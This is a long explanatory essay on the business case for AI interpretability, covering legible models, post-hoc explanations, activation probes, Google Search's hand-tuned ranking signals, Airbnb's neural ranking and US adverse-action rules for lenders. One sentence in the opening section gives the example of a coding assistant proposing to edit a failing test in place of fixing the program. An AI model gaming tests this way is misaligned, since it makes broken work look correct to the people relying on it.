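# When interpretability pays for itself commercially and when it is pure cost

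## What counts as interpretability and how it could pay

Interpretability is the degree to which people can find out why a system produced an output. This is usually easy with ordinary software, because a programmer wrote the rules and someone else can read them. In machine learning, a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a model until its answers fit a large set of examples. Nobody picks those numbers one by one, so a model can predict very well even when its makers cannot say how. People call such a model opaque, or a black box.

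Companies that build or buy AI systems have commercial reasons to want them to be interpretable. An engineer who can see the cause of a fault fixes it sooner, and a regulator may refuse a product whose decisions nobody can explain. But interpretability costs money and sometimes reduces accuracy, so it is not obvious in advance whether a company will profit from it.

According to *No silver bullet*, a paper on the logic of explaining models, researchers have no rigorous definition of an "interpretable model" and will probably never agree on one. Treating interpretability as a matter of degree avoids most of that dispute but leaves open who needs to understand the model. For example, a firm's engineers may fully understand a scoring formula that the customers it scores have never seen.

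### Four routes to an answer

Legible design means building a system so that people can read and check its working parts directly. A short list of if-then rules that predicts rearrest from a person's age, sex and past offences is one example. Another is an additive model, which computes

prediction = a + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

where a is a constant, each x is one input (age, say, or income) and each f is a separate curve. Because the model only adds the curves up, an analyst can plot each one, notice that the curve for age bends the wrong way, and edit it. The drawback follows from the same formula. No sum of separate curves can represent a risk that depends on two inputs in combination, such as two chemicals that are harmless alone and dangerous together. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) identifies data full of such interactions as the place where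 additive models lose accuracy.

An after-the-fact explanation uses a separate method to account for an opaque model's output, leaving the model unchanged. The widely used SHAP method applies a formula from game theory to divide a prediction among the inputs. It might show a lender, for example, that an applicant's debts lowered the score by 40 points. Such explanations are approximations, and their quality can be measured. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) rebuilt models' predictions from the explanations alone by adding up the effect that each method assigned to each input. Across 13 real data sets, the SHAP version reproduced about 80% of the variation in the original models' outputs on unseen cases. The version from LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one case at a time, reproduced 54%, or 76% after rescaling. Some of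 the shortfall is unavoidable because a sum of single-input effects cannot represent interactions between inputs.

Reading activations means looking at the numbers a neural network computes between input and output as it runs. A probe is a small classifier that engineers train on those numbers to detect one property, such as whether the message a chatbot is processing contains personal data. A probe finds only what its makers decided to look for. When researchers don't know what to look for, they can train a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that represents the activations as a few active features out of very many, and then try to label the features. They use features rather than single neurons because most neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei reports that Anthropic, the AI developer he runs, found over 30 million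 features in one mid-sized commercial model, and guesses that even a small model may hold a billion concepts or more.

A language model can also produce a chain of thought, which is the text it writes on the way to an answer. An engineer reading one might find a coding assistant proposing to edit the failing test instead of the faulty program. This method requires hardly any special tools, but it works only if the text at least partly reflects how the model reached its answer.

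### Gains, costs and the baseline

A company can gain from interpretability in four ways. Its engineers can find faults faster, a regulator can approve its product earlier, monitoring a running system can cost less, or the company can win customers who would otherwise stay away. But the company has to pay to build and run the interpretable system or explanation tool. It may also give up some performance, and rivals may learn how the product works.

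Building an interpretable model costs more than it appears to. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 tabular data sets (rows and columns, as in a spreadsheet). Methods that search for the sparsest possible structure took much longer to train, which the paper calls an "interpretability tax". In classification (sorting cases into categories), no ranking of the methods held up from one data set to the next, so a team cannot choose the best one in advance and has to try several. Explaining a model's outputs after the fact shifts the expense from building the model to running it. According to *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025), the standard LIME and SHAP software scales so badly that many organisations cannot deliver explanations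 quickly enough to offer them to users.

How much a company discloses varies most by route. It can run a probe on its own servers without revealing anything, but if it publishes a scoring formula, it reveals the product itself.

Some of these sums arise once and others recur every year, which can change whether the investment pays off. Suppose, using invented figures, that a regulator approves a legible product three months earlier than it would have approved an opaque one, and that each month on sale is worth $400,000. The firm gains $1.2 million from the earlier approval. However, the legible version cost an extra $500,000 to build, and because it performs slightly worse, it loses the firm $400,000 of business a year. The firm is $300,000 ahead after one year, but its gain is gone after 21 months, and it is $100,000 behind after two years. The losses continue for as long as it sells the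 product. The same investment would look much better for a product that the firm replaces every 18 months, particularly if each new version needs fresh approval.

The answer also depends on the baseline, the simplest or cheapest rival method, because the firm has to measure its gain against it. In the invented case, the baseline was an opaque product with no explanation attached. Suppose instead that the opaque product, with an off-the-shelf explanation tool added, would have reached the market only one month after the legible one. Legible design would then have earned $400,000 and cost $500,000, a loss of $100,000 even before any losses from customer complaints about accuracy. For a probe, the natural baseline is an LLM judge, a large language model prompted to classify the same text.

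The comparison should also run from simple models to complex ones. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with a linear model or a decision tree, moving up through additive models, and measuring how much each step in complexity improves performance. A company that goes straight to an opaque model doesn't learn how much it gained from the added complexity.

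### Amodei's advantage and Rudin's objection

Amodei's essay is mostly about safety, but it also predicts that Anthropic will try to "apply interpretability commercially to create a unique advantage", especially in industries that particularly value explanations of decisions. His example is mortgage lending, where the law requires explanations, so some models can't be used at all because they are opaque. In the terms used above, this is a claim that interpretability can bring extra sales.

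Amodei's forecast is part of an appeal to Google DeepMind and OpenAI to spend more on interpretability research, and in the next sentence he tells competitors who dislike the prospect to invest as well. The forecast mentions no customer, product or revenue. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he said interpretability had "no commercial value for the first four years" of Anthropic's work on it and that some was only starting to appear in the distance, according to The Singju Post's transcript. The forecast therefore had little sales history behind it and is worth testing rather than taking on trust.

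In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, calls it a "myth" that accuracy and interpretability necessarily trade off. Her claim is narrower than its reputation suggests, since it applies most strongly to structured data whose columns mean something, such as age or number of arrests. She also concedes that legible models can take a lot of computation and a lot of domain experts' time.

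Part of the argument concerns improvements made after the first model is trained. Rudin worked on predicting electrical grid failures in New York City from messy records, including cable accounts going back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The large improvements came from reading the results, finding errors in the data, fixing them and training again. The most accurate models at the end were sparse ones that people could read.

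Rudin argues that firms sell opaque models because they profit from keeping them secret. COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, draws on more than 130 factors and requires a software licence. A list of three rules, using age, sex and prior offences, predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS on records from Broward County, Florida. Anyone can copy three rules, so a firm could not charge for each prediction they make. COMPAS is opaque because it is a trade secret, and it would apparently be readable if its owner published it. The seller also does not suffer the harm when a wrong score leads to extra years in prison.

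Amodei and Rudin disagree less than they seem to, because Amodei is talking about large neural networks, for which no one has a three-rule substitute, and Rudin is talking about tabular data, for which one often exists. They do disagree about what a customer receives. A firm can sell explanations of single decisions and still charge a premium for a model it keeps secret. Rudin objects that such an explanation cannot be entirely faithful, since one that matched the model everywhere would make the model redundant. *Interpretable (not just posthoc-explainable) medical claims modeling for discharge placement* argues that heavy existing investment in opaque models encourages companies to market after-the-fact explanations as a replacement for interpretable design.

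### How much accuracy a legible model gives up

Researchers have argued for years about how much accuracy interpretable models lose. Rudin and co-authors repeated in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) that such models are not generally less accurate, and Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, found "no strict trade-off" on tabular data. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* counters that transparent methods cannot handle many interesting real problems.

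Selbæk and Hammer's September 2026 study directly compares opaque models with an additive model and a plain linear one. It scores them by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The opaque models averaged 0.917, the additive model 0.900 and the linear model 0.883. Out of a thousand such pairs, the additive model therefore puts 100 in the wrong order and the opaque models 83. A business that ranks a few hundred cases a year would struggle to notice the difference, but it might matter a great deal to one that ranks millions.

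The data came from OpenML, a public repository. Eight of the study's 13 real data sets involve yes-or-no questions, the kind AUC applies to. They cover breast cancer, diabetes, heart disease, speech sounds, biodegradable chemicals, spam, red wine quality and white wine quality. None has more than about 5,400 rows. The study left out a well-known credit data set because most of its columns hold only two values, so the results may not carry over to lending. The opaque score is also an average over four kinds of model, whereas a company would presumably deploy the best one.

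Selbæk and Hammer think their results weigh against Rudin's view but don't settle the matter. A predictor built only from SHAP explanations reached 0.895, almost the same as the additive model. A company could therefore keep the opaque model's accuracy and still show users nearly everything an additive model would have shown them, as measured by prediction. They acknowledge that whether a rejected applicant could contest the decision is a separate question.

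Additive models fall further behind in a larger comparison. *TabArena* (2025) is a running benchmark that rates tabular methods using Elo, the chess rating system where the gap between two ratings gives the chance that one player beats the other. The benchmark fixes an untuned random forest, which averages many decision trees, at 1,000 points (*Xiaomi-TabLDM*, 2026). *TabAbax* (2026) lists the November 2026 standings of 99 methods on 51 data sets. The additive entry is the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), which can also include terms for pairs of inputs. LightGBM is a popular opaque method that combines many decision trees, and Kumo-Tabular is the current leader.

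| Method | Elo | Share of comparisons won | Average amount by which the best method's error is lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular, default settings | 1,957.2 | 94.6% | 4.4% |
| LightGBM, tuned and combined | 1,410.5 | 61.6% | 17.1% |
| EBM, tuned and combined | 1,254.2 | 44.9% | 20.6% |
| EBM, default settings | 1,191.5 | 38.1% | 22.2% |
| LightGBM, default settings | 1,183.8 | 37.3% | 21.3% |
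| Linear model, tuned and combined | 987.8 | 19.3% | 33.8% |

Elo counts a narrow win the same as a large one, so the last column is a better guide to the financial stakes. The additive model performs slightly worse than LightGBM overall and about the same at default settings, which matters because many firms never tune their models. It does worse at predicting quantities than at sorting cases into categories. It performs much worse than Kumo-Tabular, the leader, and the Elo gap implies that Kumo-Tabular should win on about 98 data sets in 100.

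That second gap is new. LightGBM ranked third in *TabArena*'s June 2025 table, but by November 2026 it had fallen to 25th, behind mostly pretrained networks that can make predictions on a new table without tuning. These networks are opaque even by the field's standards. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) reports some readable structure in the activations of one family of them, but describes current understanding of how they compute their predictions as very limited. Rudin's claim held up reasonably well against the opaque models of 2018, but the best opaque models have since improved, so the penalty for using a legible model has grown.

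Rudin would object that any leaderboard holds the data fixed, and so leaves out the repairs that made the difference in New York. That objection is fair, and it applies to all of these comparisons. But a company can make such repairs and still sell an opaque model. It can pay once for a legible additive model, use it to find the broken columns, fix them, and then train the opaque model on the repaired data, keeping the opaque model's accuracy.

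## Google Search's hand-built ranking signals

Google's search ranking was a long commercial test of Rudin's argument about repairs. For most of its history, Google ranked web pages with formulas that its engineers could read and adjust, and it kept many of them after opaque alternatives became available. Google normally keeps the details secret, but many became public because the US Justice Department sued the company in October 2020 for monopolising search. A federal court in Washington ruled in 2024 that Google had broken antitrust law, and in 2025 it heard arguments about remedies, including whether Google should share data with rivals. The exhibits include internal emails, slides and notes of interviews with engineers.

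The most direct account of why Google built its ranking signals by hand comes from HJ Kim, an engineer who spent years developing them. A signal is a number that measures one thing about a page, such as how many other pages link to it. In *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), a set of notes published by the U.S. Department of Justice, Kim explains that engineers built almost every signal by hand so that "if anything breaks Google knows what to fix". Kim calls this a big advantage over Microsoft, whose search engine Bing relied on complex machine-learned functions that were hard to repair. The evidence for Google's motive is much stronger than the evidence for its advantage over Bing.

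### How engineers build and adjust a signal

One of Google's basic signals measures how long users stayed on a page before they returned to the search results. Engineers have to convert that raw time into a score. They often use a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

x is the time in seconds, m is the time at which the score reaches 0.5, and k sets how steeply the curve rises. With invented values of m = 30 and k = 0.1, a 10-second visit scores 0.12 and a 60-second visit scores 0.95.

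According to Kim's notes, engineers occasionally pick the midpoint by looking at the data. For most signals they run a regression, which fits the curve to page content, clicks and the judgements of human raters. Google's hand-built signals therefore involve statistics, and some involve simple machine learning. Google's internal presentation *Lessons from the Deep* arranges the options on a spectrum from counting and rules of thumb, through simple models, to deep learning (training neural networks with many layers). A signal at the simple end is legible because it has few enough adjustable numbers for someone to plot the curve and see what each one does.

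Suppose engineers notice that good currency-conversion pages rank too low. Users read the exchange rate and leave after eight seconds, and the curve above scores such a visit at only 0.10. An engineer can lower the midpoint to five seconds for only that type of query, which raises the score to 0.57. Before making the change, the engineer knows which results could move.

Google then has to combine the signals. Notes of another call, which the U.S. Department of Justice published as *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), describe more than 100 raw signals feeding into a smaller number of top-level ones. Nayak is Google's vice president of search. Each top-level signal is a weighted sum of logarithms:

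top-level signal = w₁ log r₁ + w₂ log r₂ + …

where each r is a raw signal and each w its weight. Because of the logarithms, doubling a raw signal adds the same amount whether it started at ten or at 10,000. Google also makes the signals monotonic, so that raising one always pushes a page in the same direction.

During the call, Nayak typed in a query and opened an internal debugging window. It listed the ten results with a score for each top-level signal and a total, and it could show any two results side by side. Each signal makes a separate contribution, as in an additive model, so an engineer who finds a bad page ranked above a good one can compare their scores to find the signal responsible.

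### One fault and two ways to repair it

Nayak's notes describe an early signal that compared how often Google showed a link with how often users clicked it. People click the top result partly because it is at the top, so the signal favored pages that already ranked highly. For the query "currency conversion", the first link might be reasonable but no better than the one below it. A Google engineer fixed this by adjusting the signal for position.

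Google has not published the formula, but an example with invented figures shows how such a correction could work. Suppose link A appears first 1,000 times and gets 300 clicks, and link B appears second 1,000 times and gets 150. The original signal scores them 0.30 and 0.15. If links in general get clicks 30% of the time in first place and 10% in second, dividing by those averages gives A a score of 1.0 and B a score of 1.5, so B should move up. The engineer has changed one formula and can calculate its new value for any page.

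A neural network trained on the same clicks would pick up the same bias, but it would have no click formula to correct, so engineers would have to change the training instead. For example, they could give the network each result's position as an input during training, then use the same position for every result when it ranks real searches. This can remove the bias, but retraining may change any of the network's internal numbers, which may also change results unrelated to the fault. Engineers would have to run tests to find out which ones.

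Google is unusually good at testing changes, so predicting their effects is less valuable. Nayak described the process under oath in October 2023 (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Transcript of Bench Trial*, 2023). Google had about 16,000 human raters around the world. Engineers could usually test an idea without approval on a standing set of perhaps 15,000 queries, and raters had already scored most of the results. A chart presented in court showed 616,386 such experiments. A company that can test changes this easily can use a model whose behaviour it can't predict, though it still has to work out why a test failed.

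Some problems also take a long time to fix even when the signals are legible. Google once judged a page's quality partly by how many other pages linked to it, and content farms exploited this by paying students 50 cents an article to produce thousands of worthless articles. Google's engineers could see how the farms exploited the signal, but adjusting a curve was not enough to fix the problem. Kim started a page quality team around that time, about 17 years before the call, and said its work was still continuing.

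### Evidence from before the lawsuit

Kim was not under oath, and Google's lawyers, expert witness and economic consultants took part in the call. Google was arguing at the time that rivals could use shared data to copy its signals. It had a reason to present those signals as hard to invent and easy to reverse engineer with that data, a point that appears repeatedly in the notes.

Older evidence supports Kim on the motive, though. In March 2017 Gary Illyes of Google said at a conference that machine learning would not take over most ranking algorithms because it was too hard to debug, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google: Machine Learning Won't Take Over The Google Algorithm* (2017). In December 2018 the Google engineer Eric Lehman predicted in an email to colleagues that a deep learning system would soon clearly outperform the company's 20-year accumulation of relevance algorithms.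 In the exchange that followed, included in the exhibit *Thought for the holidays* (Grushetsky, Gray and Lehman, 2023), one colleague said the team valued its hand-crafted systems because engineers could make narrow changes with predictable effects, foresee errors, and avoid depending too directly on metrics.

The same colleague wanted to give deep models those qualities, as well as giving the "understandable" models the accuracy of deep ones. So by early 2019, at least some of the people who valued legibility were already planning for a system that wasn't built around it.

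### How learned models came in anyway

Nayak testified that Google used little machine learning in search between 2004 and 2014 because the team thought it essential to understand in detail how its systems worked. Former employees recall that the policy came from Amit Singhal, who ran search ranking at the time.

In 2015 Google launched RankBrain, a neural network that estimates how relevant a page is to a query. Nayak called it the biggest improvement in search quality from any single launch in memory. RankBrain was harder to interpret than the hand-built signals and used more computing power. According to the District Court's transcript, it used too much to run on hundreds or thousands of results, so Google applied it only to the top 20 or 30. Signals that needed less computation had already cut tens of thousands of candidates to a few hundred. The hand-built signals therefore survived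 partly because they were fast, and Google might have kept many of them even if nobody had cared about interpreting them.

DeepRank followed a few years later. It uses BERT, a Google language model that interprets each word using the words around it. Nayak gave the example of someone searching "can you get medicine for someone pharmacy". Google had been returning a page about filling prescriptions, missing that the user wanted to collect medicine for another person. With DeepRank, it also found a page on whether a friend or relative can pick up a prescription. It is hard to see which curve in the older signals an engineer could have adjusted to fix this.

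But Google's engineers couldn't say exactly what DeepRank had learned. Nayak was confident that it had learned something about both language and the world, but would be "hard-pressed to give you a crisp statement". DeepRank also cost more to train than RankBrain. Google staff wrote in a 2019 presentation that they were not handing ranking over entirely to deep learning, partly because it was "still a black box". Nayak agreed in court that handing everything to such a system would be risky and would make search very hard to control.

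Google recovered some of the lost interpretability. According to the Justice Department's notes of the Nayak call, engineers found they could break DeepRank's output down into signals resembling the traditional ones, and combining the two sets of signals gave better results than before. Kim mentioned a related system, eDeepRank, meant to split language-model signals into more transparent components, but didn't know much about how it works. Neither set of notes includes a measure of how faithful these breakdowns are.

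RankEmbed, another learned system, represents queries and pages as points in the same mathematical space and retrieves the pages nearest to a query. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's September ruling on remedies, *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), Google trained it on a hundredth of the data that earlier ranking models needed and got better results. Nayak testified in 2023 that the version built on BERT particularly helped with rare queries, but the 2025 notes describe RankEmbed as sometimes poor on such queries. The two statements may refer to different versions, but Nayak's deserves more weight because it was made under oath.

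In 2024 Google moved further from its old approach by launching AI Overviews, which show a summary written by a language model above the search results. A Google executive testified that US searches have risen by 1.5% to 2% since the launch, and that people who use the summaries search more and are more satisfied. Engineers can still look up in the debugging window why a page ranked where it did. But the window only shows how pages scored, so it can't explain why the model wrote a particular sentence, which matters because language models sometimes invent facts. By January 2025, Google was redesigning its search system from the ground up to give language models a larger role, according to Nayak's notes.

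### Why Airbnb gave up less

Airbnb adopted neural networks with much less hesitation than Google. Haldar, Abdool and colleagues (2018) explain in *Applying Deep Learning To Airbnb Search* that the company had been ranking listings with gradient-boosted decision trees, an opaque method in the same family as LightGBM, and that improvements had stalled. Airbnb therefore had less interpretability to lose by switching than Google did.

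*Improving Deep Learning For Airbnb Search* (2020) reports that the switch increased bookings. The team at first thought it could now draw on many ideas from machine learning research, but after the launch it had to completely rethink how to improve the model. Opaque models take work to maintain too, and Airbnb evidently found that work worthwhile. However, these are the company's own accounts of projects it considered successful, and a company whose switch had failed would be less likely to publish.

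In a later test, Airbnb's engineers looked at pairs of listings and tried to pick the one a guest had booked. *Learning to Rank for Maps at Airbnb* (2024) reports that the engineers were right 70% of the time and the ranking model 88%. If both figures cover the same pairs, the model was right in at least 71% of the cases where the two disagreed. (The model was wrong on 12% of pairs and the engineers on 30%. If they never erred on the same pair, they disagreed on 42%, and the model was right on 30 of those 42. Any overlap in their errors raises the model's share.) An Airbnb engineer who thinks a ranking looks wrong is therefore usually mistaken, at least about what guests will book, which makes it less useful to let engineers correct the model by hand.

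Airbnb later brought back some structure. *Optimizing Airbnb Search Journey with Multi-task Learning* (Tan, Tang and colleagues, 2023) describes a neural ranker made of four modules with separate jobs, which the company deployed in four products. The paper gives easier reuse as the reason for the modular design. Engineers can also see which module does what, though each module is still a neural network.

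The two companies also differ in how well they can measure success. A booking is a clear outcome that earns Airbnb money, and hosts can't easily fake large numbers of them. Google has no equally reliable measure for web search. According to Nayak's notes, it avoids simply predicting clicks because they are easy to manipulate and a poor guide to whether a user was satisfied. A company that can't fully trust the number it is optimising needs another way to notice when a system has gone wrong, and readable signals provide one. Google's advertising business fits this explanation. It earns most of Google's revenue and has a fairly direct measure of success, and according to the 2018–19 emails, it already ran on what was essentially an end-to-end deep learning system.

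### Whether a challenger could have afforded it

Kim credited legible signals with giving Google an advantage over Bing, but the notes cite no evidence about how Microsoft's engineers worked. Nayak testified that he had never worked at Microsoft and could only guess at the details of its system. He had heard that Microsoft used a lot of machine learning, but not that it used more than Google between 2015 and 2017. Google's market share can't settle whether legible signals gave it an advantage either. The court found that Google had paid billions for agreements that made it the default search engine on phones and browsers, and that these agreements kept rivals from gathering the data they needed to compete.

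Navboost, one of the most powerful signals in Google's hand-built system, is essentially a large table of which results users clicked for each query over the past 13 months. One engineer in the 2018–19 emails was "pretty sure" that it improved clicks more than the rest of ranking combined. The table is easy to read, but it can't help rank results for a query that nobody has typed before. By the District Court's figures, Google collects as much data in 13 months as Bing would in more than 17 years, or roughly 16 times as much per month, so the same table built from Bing's data would have had far more empty entries.

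A learned model can partly fill such gaps by treating similar queries alike. Lehman pointed out in 2018 that BERT could replace huge amounts of user feedback with learning from ordinary text, and warned that a rival, or even a startup, might use this to overtake Google. Bing's reliance on machine learning may therefore have resulted from its small market share rather than caused it. The early learned systems still needed user data, however. Google could not train RankBrain on raters' judgements alone, and at first used the same 13 months of clicks for it as for Navboost.

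A small company could have built some of the legible signals. A curve with two adjustable numbers needs little data, and Nayak's notes suggest that a few hundred queries and their results would be enough to approximate certain Google signals. That estimate helped Google's case against sharing data, and the court thought the company's fears of imitation were overstated. But approximating a finished curve costs much less than discovering which curves are useful. Kim described a team that worked continuously on topicality, Google's measure of how well a page matches a query, until about five years before the call. Google could spread the cost of that team over billions of searches, while a challenger would have had to pay for similar work from a much smaller income.

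Readable signals probably paid for themselves at Google by making faults easier to trace in a system that spammers constantly attacked, although there is no published estimate of what the saved time was worth. A challenger would have done better to start with a learned model and add readable signals for recurring faults. Google itself now accepts faster, less thorough ranking in some newer products. Its Gemini models get facts from the web through FastSearch, a service based on RankEmbed's signals that is faster than ordinary Google Search but retrieves fewer pages and ranks them less well.

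## Credit scoring, where lenders must give reasons

When a US lender refuses someone a loan, federal law requires it to give reasons. It therefore has less freedom than Google, which could decide for itself how much of its ranking system its engineers should be able to read. The lender looks for the cheapest way to produce reasons that satisfy the law, and the baseline is an opaque model with an explanation tool attached.

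### What a lender has to disclose

The duty to give reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a 1974 law against discrimination in lending, and from Regulation B, the rules that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issues under it. The rules call a refusal an "adverse action". Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender must send an adverse action notice within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The notice must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. A lender can't give as its only reason that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or missed the qualifying score.

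The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary, sets no fixed number of reasons, but the CFPB thinks more than four are unlikely to help. The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually scored, and the lender can't leave out a factor that was a principal reason. If a lender's model lowers applicants' scores for the age of their car, the notice must list "age of automobile", even if the applicant can't see how that relates to repaying a loan.

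The duty is light in other ways. A lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. The applicant learns perhaps four of the inputs but not their weights, so a rival would learn very little from the notice.

Lenders that buy scores from a credit bureau can't just pass on the bureau's explanation. A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires them to disclose a score they relied on and the key factors that lowered it, but this disclosure doesn't satisfy their duty to explain the refusal. A lender that refuses someone over unpaid debts on a credit report has to give those debts as the reason.

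### What regulators changed in 2025 and 2026

On May 12, 2025, the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, including two about adverse action notices (*Withdrawn Guidance*). *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) had told lenders that they had to give specific reasons even when they used a complex algorithm. Circular 2023-03 had warned them against relying too heavily on the regulation's sample forms, which list common reasons for refusal.

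Despite the withdrawals, Regulation B, which the circulars interpreted, still requires lenders to give specific reasons. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, points out in *Federal Agency Interpretation* that the CFPB withdrew the documents because it had adopted a general policy against issuing guidance, and did not question their contents. The warning about sample forms also remains in the official commentary. According to a copy of the Federal Reserve's version that CustomsMobile last checked for updates in August 2026, a lender can't comply by ticking the closest reason on the list if its real reason isn't there.

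The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, effective July 21. According to *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the rule drops all references to disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral-looking policy hits one group harder than another. It also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and puts new conditions on credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. Lenders must still give reasons, but dropping disparate impact weakens a commercial motive for interpretability, since lenders had looked inside their models partly to find inputs that acted as stand-ins for race. Greenberg Traurig cautions that courts may not accept the CFPB's reading of the law.

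Regulators also expect banks to understand their own models. From 2011 the main guidance was SR 11-7, a Federal Reserve letter on "model risk", the danger of losses from relying on a model that is wrong or misused. On April 17, 2026, three banking agencies replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance still recommends that independent experts criticise each important model and have enough standing to get it changed. It also treats complexity as adding to a model's risk.

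However, a bank can follow the revised guidance without being able to explain its model. To check whether a model is conceptually sound, it may use "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models", so it could validate an opaque score by comparing it with a different score. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and examiners will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it. They can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

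In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published a framework for examining banks' use of AI, including in credit decisions. The OCC notes that the April principles apply to models that are neither generative nor agentic, which covers ordinary credit scores. The new framework is meant more for systems such as chatbots and AI agents. Morrison Foerster, in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), found that it contains no new requirements for banks. (Federal agencies now call AI "super intelligence".) Schroeder reported for Reuters, in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (2026), that banks typically comply closely with such guidance, so they may take the framework seriously anyway.

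Better Markets, a group that campaigns for tougher financial regulation, says the framework ignores the risk of AI rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason. The group wants a guaranteed explanation for every refusal made with AI, and independent audits of lending models, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). Regulation B already meets much of the first demand, at least for consumers. The audits would be a bigger change, because applicants can't check whether the reasons they receive are the true ones.

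States can require more. From January 1, 2027, a Colorado law will require banks to disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show refused applicants all the data the AI used, and offer a way to correct mistakes (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). The state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). A duty to show all the data could favour simpler models. A letter listing four reasons is short whether a model has 12 inputs or 500, but a bank using 500 inputs has far more data to show and more disputes to handle.

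### A network whose inputs each push one way

The official commentary on Regulation B describes two acceptable ways to choose reasons from a score. A lender can compare the applicant, factor by factor, with the average for people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with the average for all applicants. It can also use any other method that gives substantially similar results. These comparisons are easy with a traditional scorecard, which adds up separate points for each factor, but harder with a neural network, where the effect of one input can depend on all the others.

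Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2022) note in *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers* that the legal demand for reasons pushed the credit bureaus Experian and Equifax to work on AI models that produce them more readily. Equifax's NeuroDecision is a neural network constrained so that each input can move the score in only one direction.

A small network of this kind has the form

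score = b + Σⱼ vⱼ g(cⱼ + Σᵢ wⱼᵢ xᵢ)

where each x is an input, each w and v is a weight that the network learns, b and each c are constants, and g is a function that never falls as its argument rises. Engineers first arrange every input so that a higher value should mean a safer borrower. For example, they use the share of a credit limit that is still unused instead of the share already spent. Then they forbid negative weights, perhaps by resetting any negative weight to zero after each step of training. Raising an input can now only raise the sum inside g or leave it alone, and the same is true of the score.

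This is the simplest way to impose the constraint, but it is stricter than necessary. A network with some negative weights can also produce a score that never falls when an input improves, but engineers need more elaborate checks to prove it.

Here is an invented network with three inputs, each scaled from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). They are payment record (p), unused credit (u) and length of credit history (h):

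score = 500 + 100 × max(0, 2p + u − 1) + 100 × max(0, u + h − 0.5)

The "max" means that a negative result counts as zero. Scores run from 500 to 850, and the lender requires 680. An applicant with p = 0.3, u = 0.2 and h = 0.5 scores 520, so the lender refuses the loan. People who only just passed have average values of p = 0.8, u = 0.6 and h = 0.6, which give a score of 690. To find the reasons for the refusal, the lender replaces the applicant's inputs with these averages one at a time and recalculates the score.

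| Input | Applicant's value | Average just above the pass mark | Score with that average swapped in | Points gained | Points gained with a perfect value of 1 instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 0.3 | 0.8 | 600 | 80 | 120 |
| Unused credit | 0.2 | 0.6 | 580 | 60 | 140 |
| Length of history | 0.5 | 0.6 | 530 | 10 | 50 |

The notice would list payment record as the first reason and unused credit as the second. The three gains add up to 150 points, but the applicant is 170 points below the average for people who barely passed. The other 20 points appear only when payment record and unused credit improve together, so they can't be attributed to either input alone.

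The last column shows that if the lender compares the applicant with a perfect record instead of a typical successful one, unused credit becomes the main reason, even though the model and the applicant are the same. A lender that gave only one reason would send a different letter depending on a choice of comparison that the applicant never sees.

A lender can make these swaps with any model, even an opaque one. The constraint adds a guarantee that a better payment record will never lower the score if the other inputs stay the same, even for applicants unlike anyone in the training data. An unconstrained network might give this applicant a lower score for a better payment record, perhaps because few people in the training data had that combination of inputs. Someone who followed the notice's hint and caught up on missed payments could then end up with a worse score.

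Regulation B doesn't require this guarantee, since a notice need not state which way a factor counted. A lender that pays for it gets reasons that are easier to defend in a dispute and more useful to the customer. But the reasons still aren't instructions for getting approved. In the example, raising the payment record to 0.8 brings the score only to 600, still 80 points short of approval.

A network loses some flexibility when it must treat a factor as always raising or always lowering risk. A person with no credit accounts and a person with 20 may both be riskier than someone with four, but such a network can only reward more accounts, or only fewer, so it will misjudge one of them. Engineers can get around this by splitting the input in two, one for having too few accounts and one for having too many. Most familiar credit factors probably don't need this. A longer record of missed payments,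 for example, rarely makes someone a safer borrower.

### Attaching an explanation tool instead

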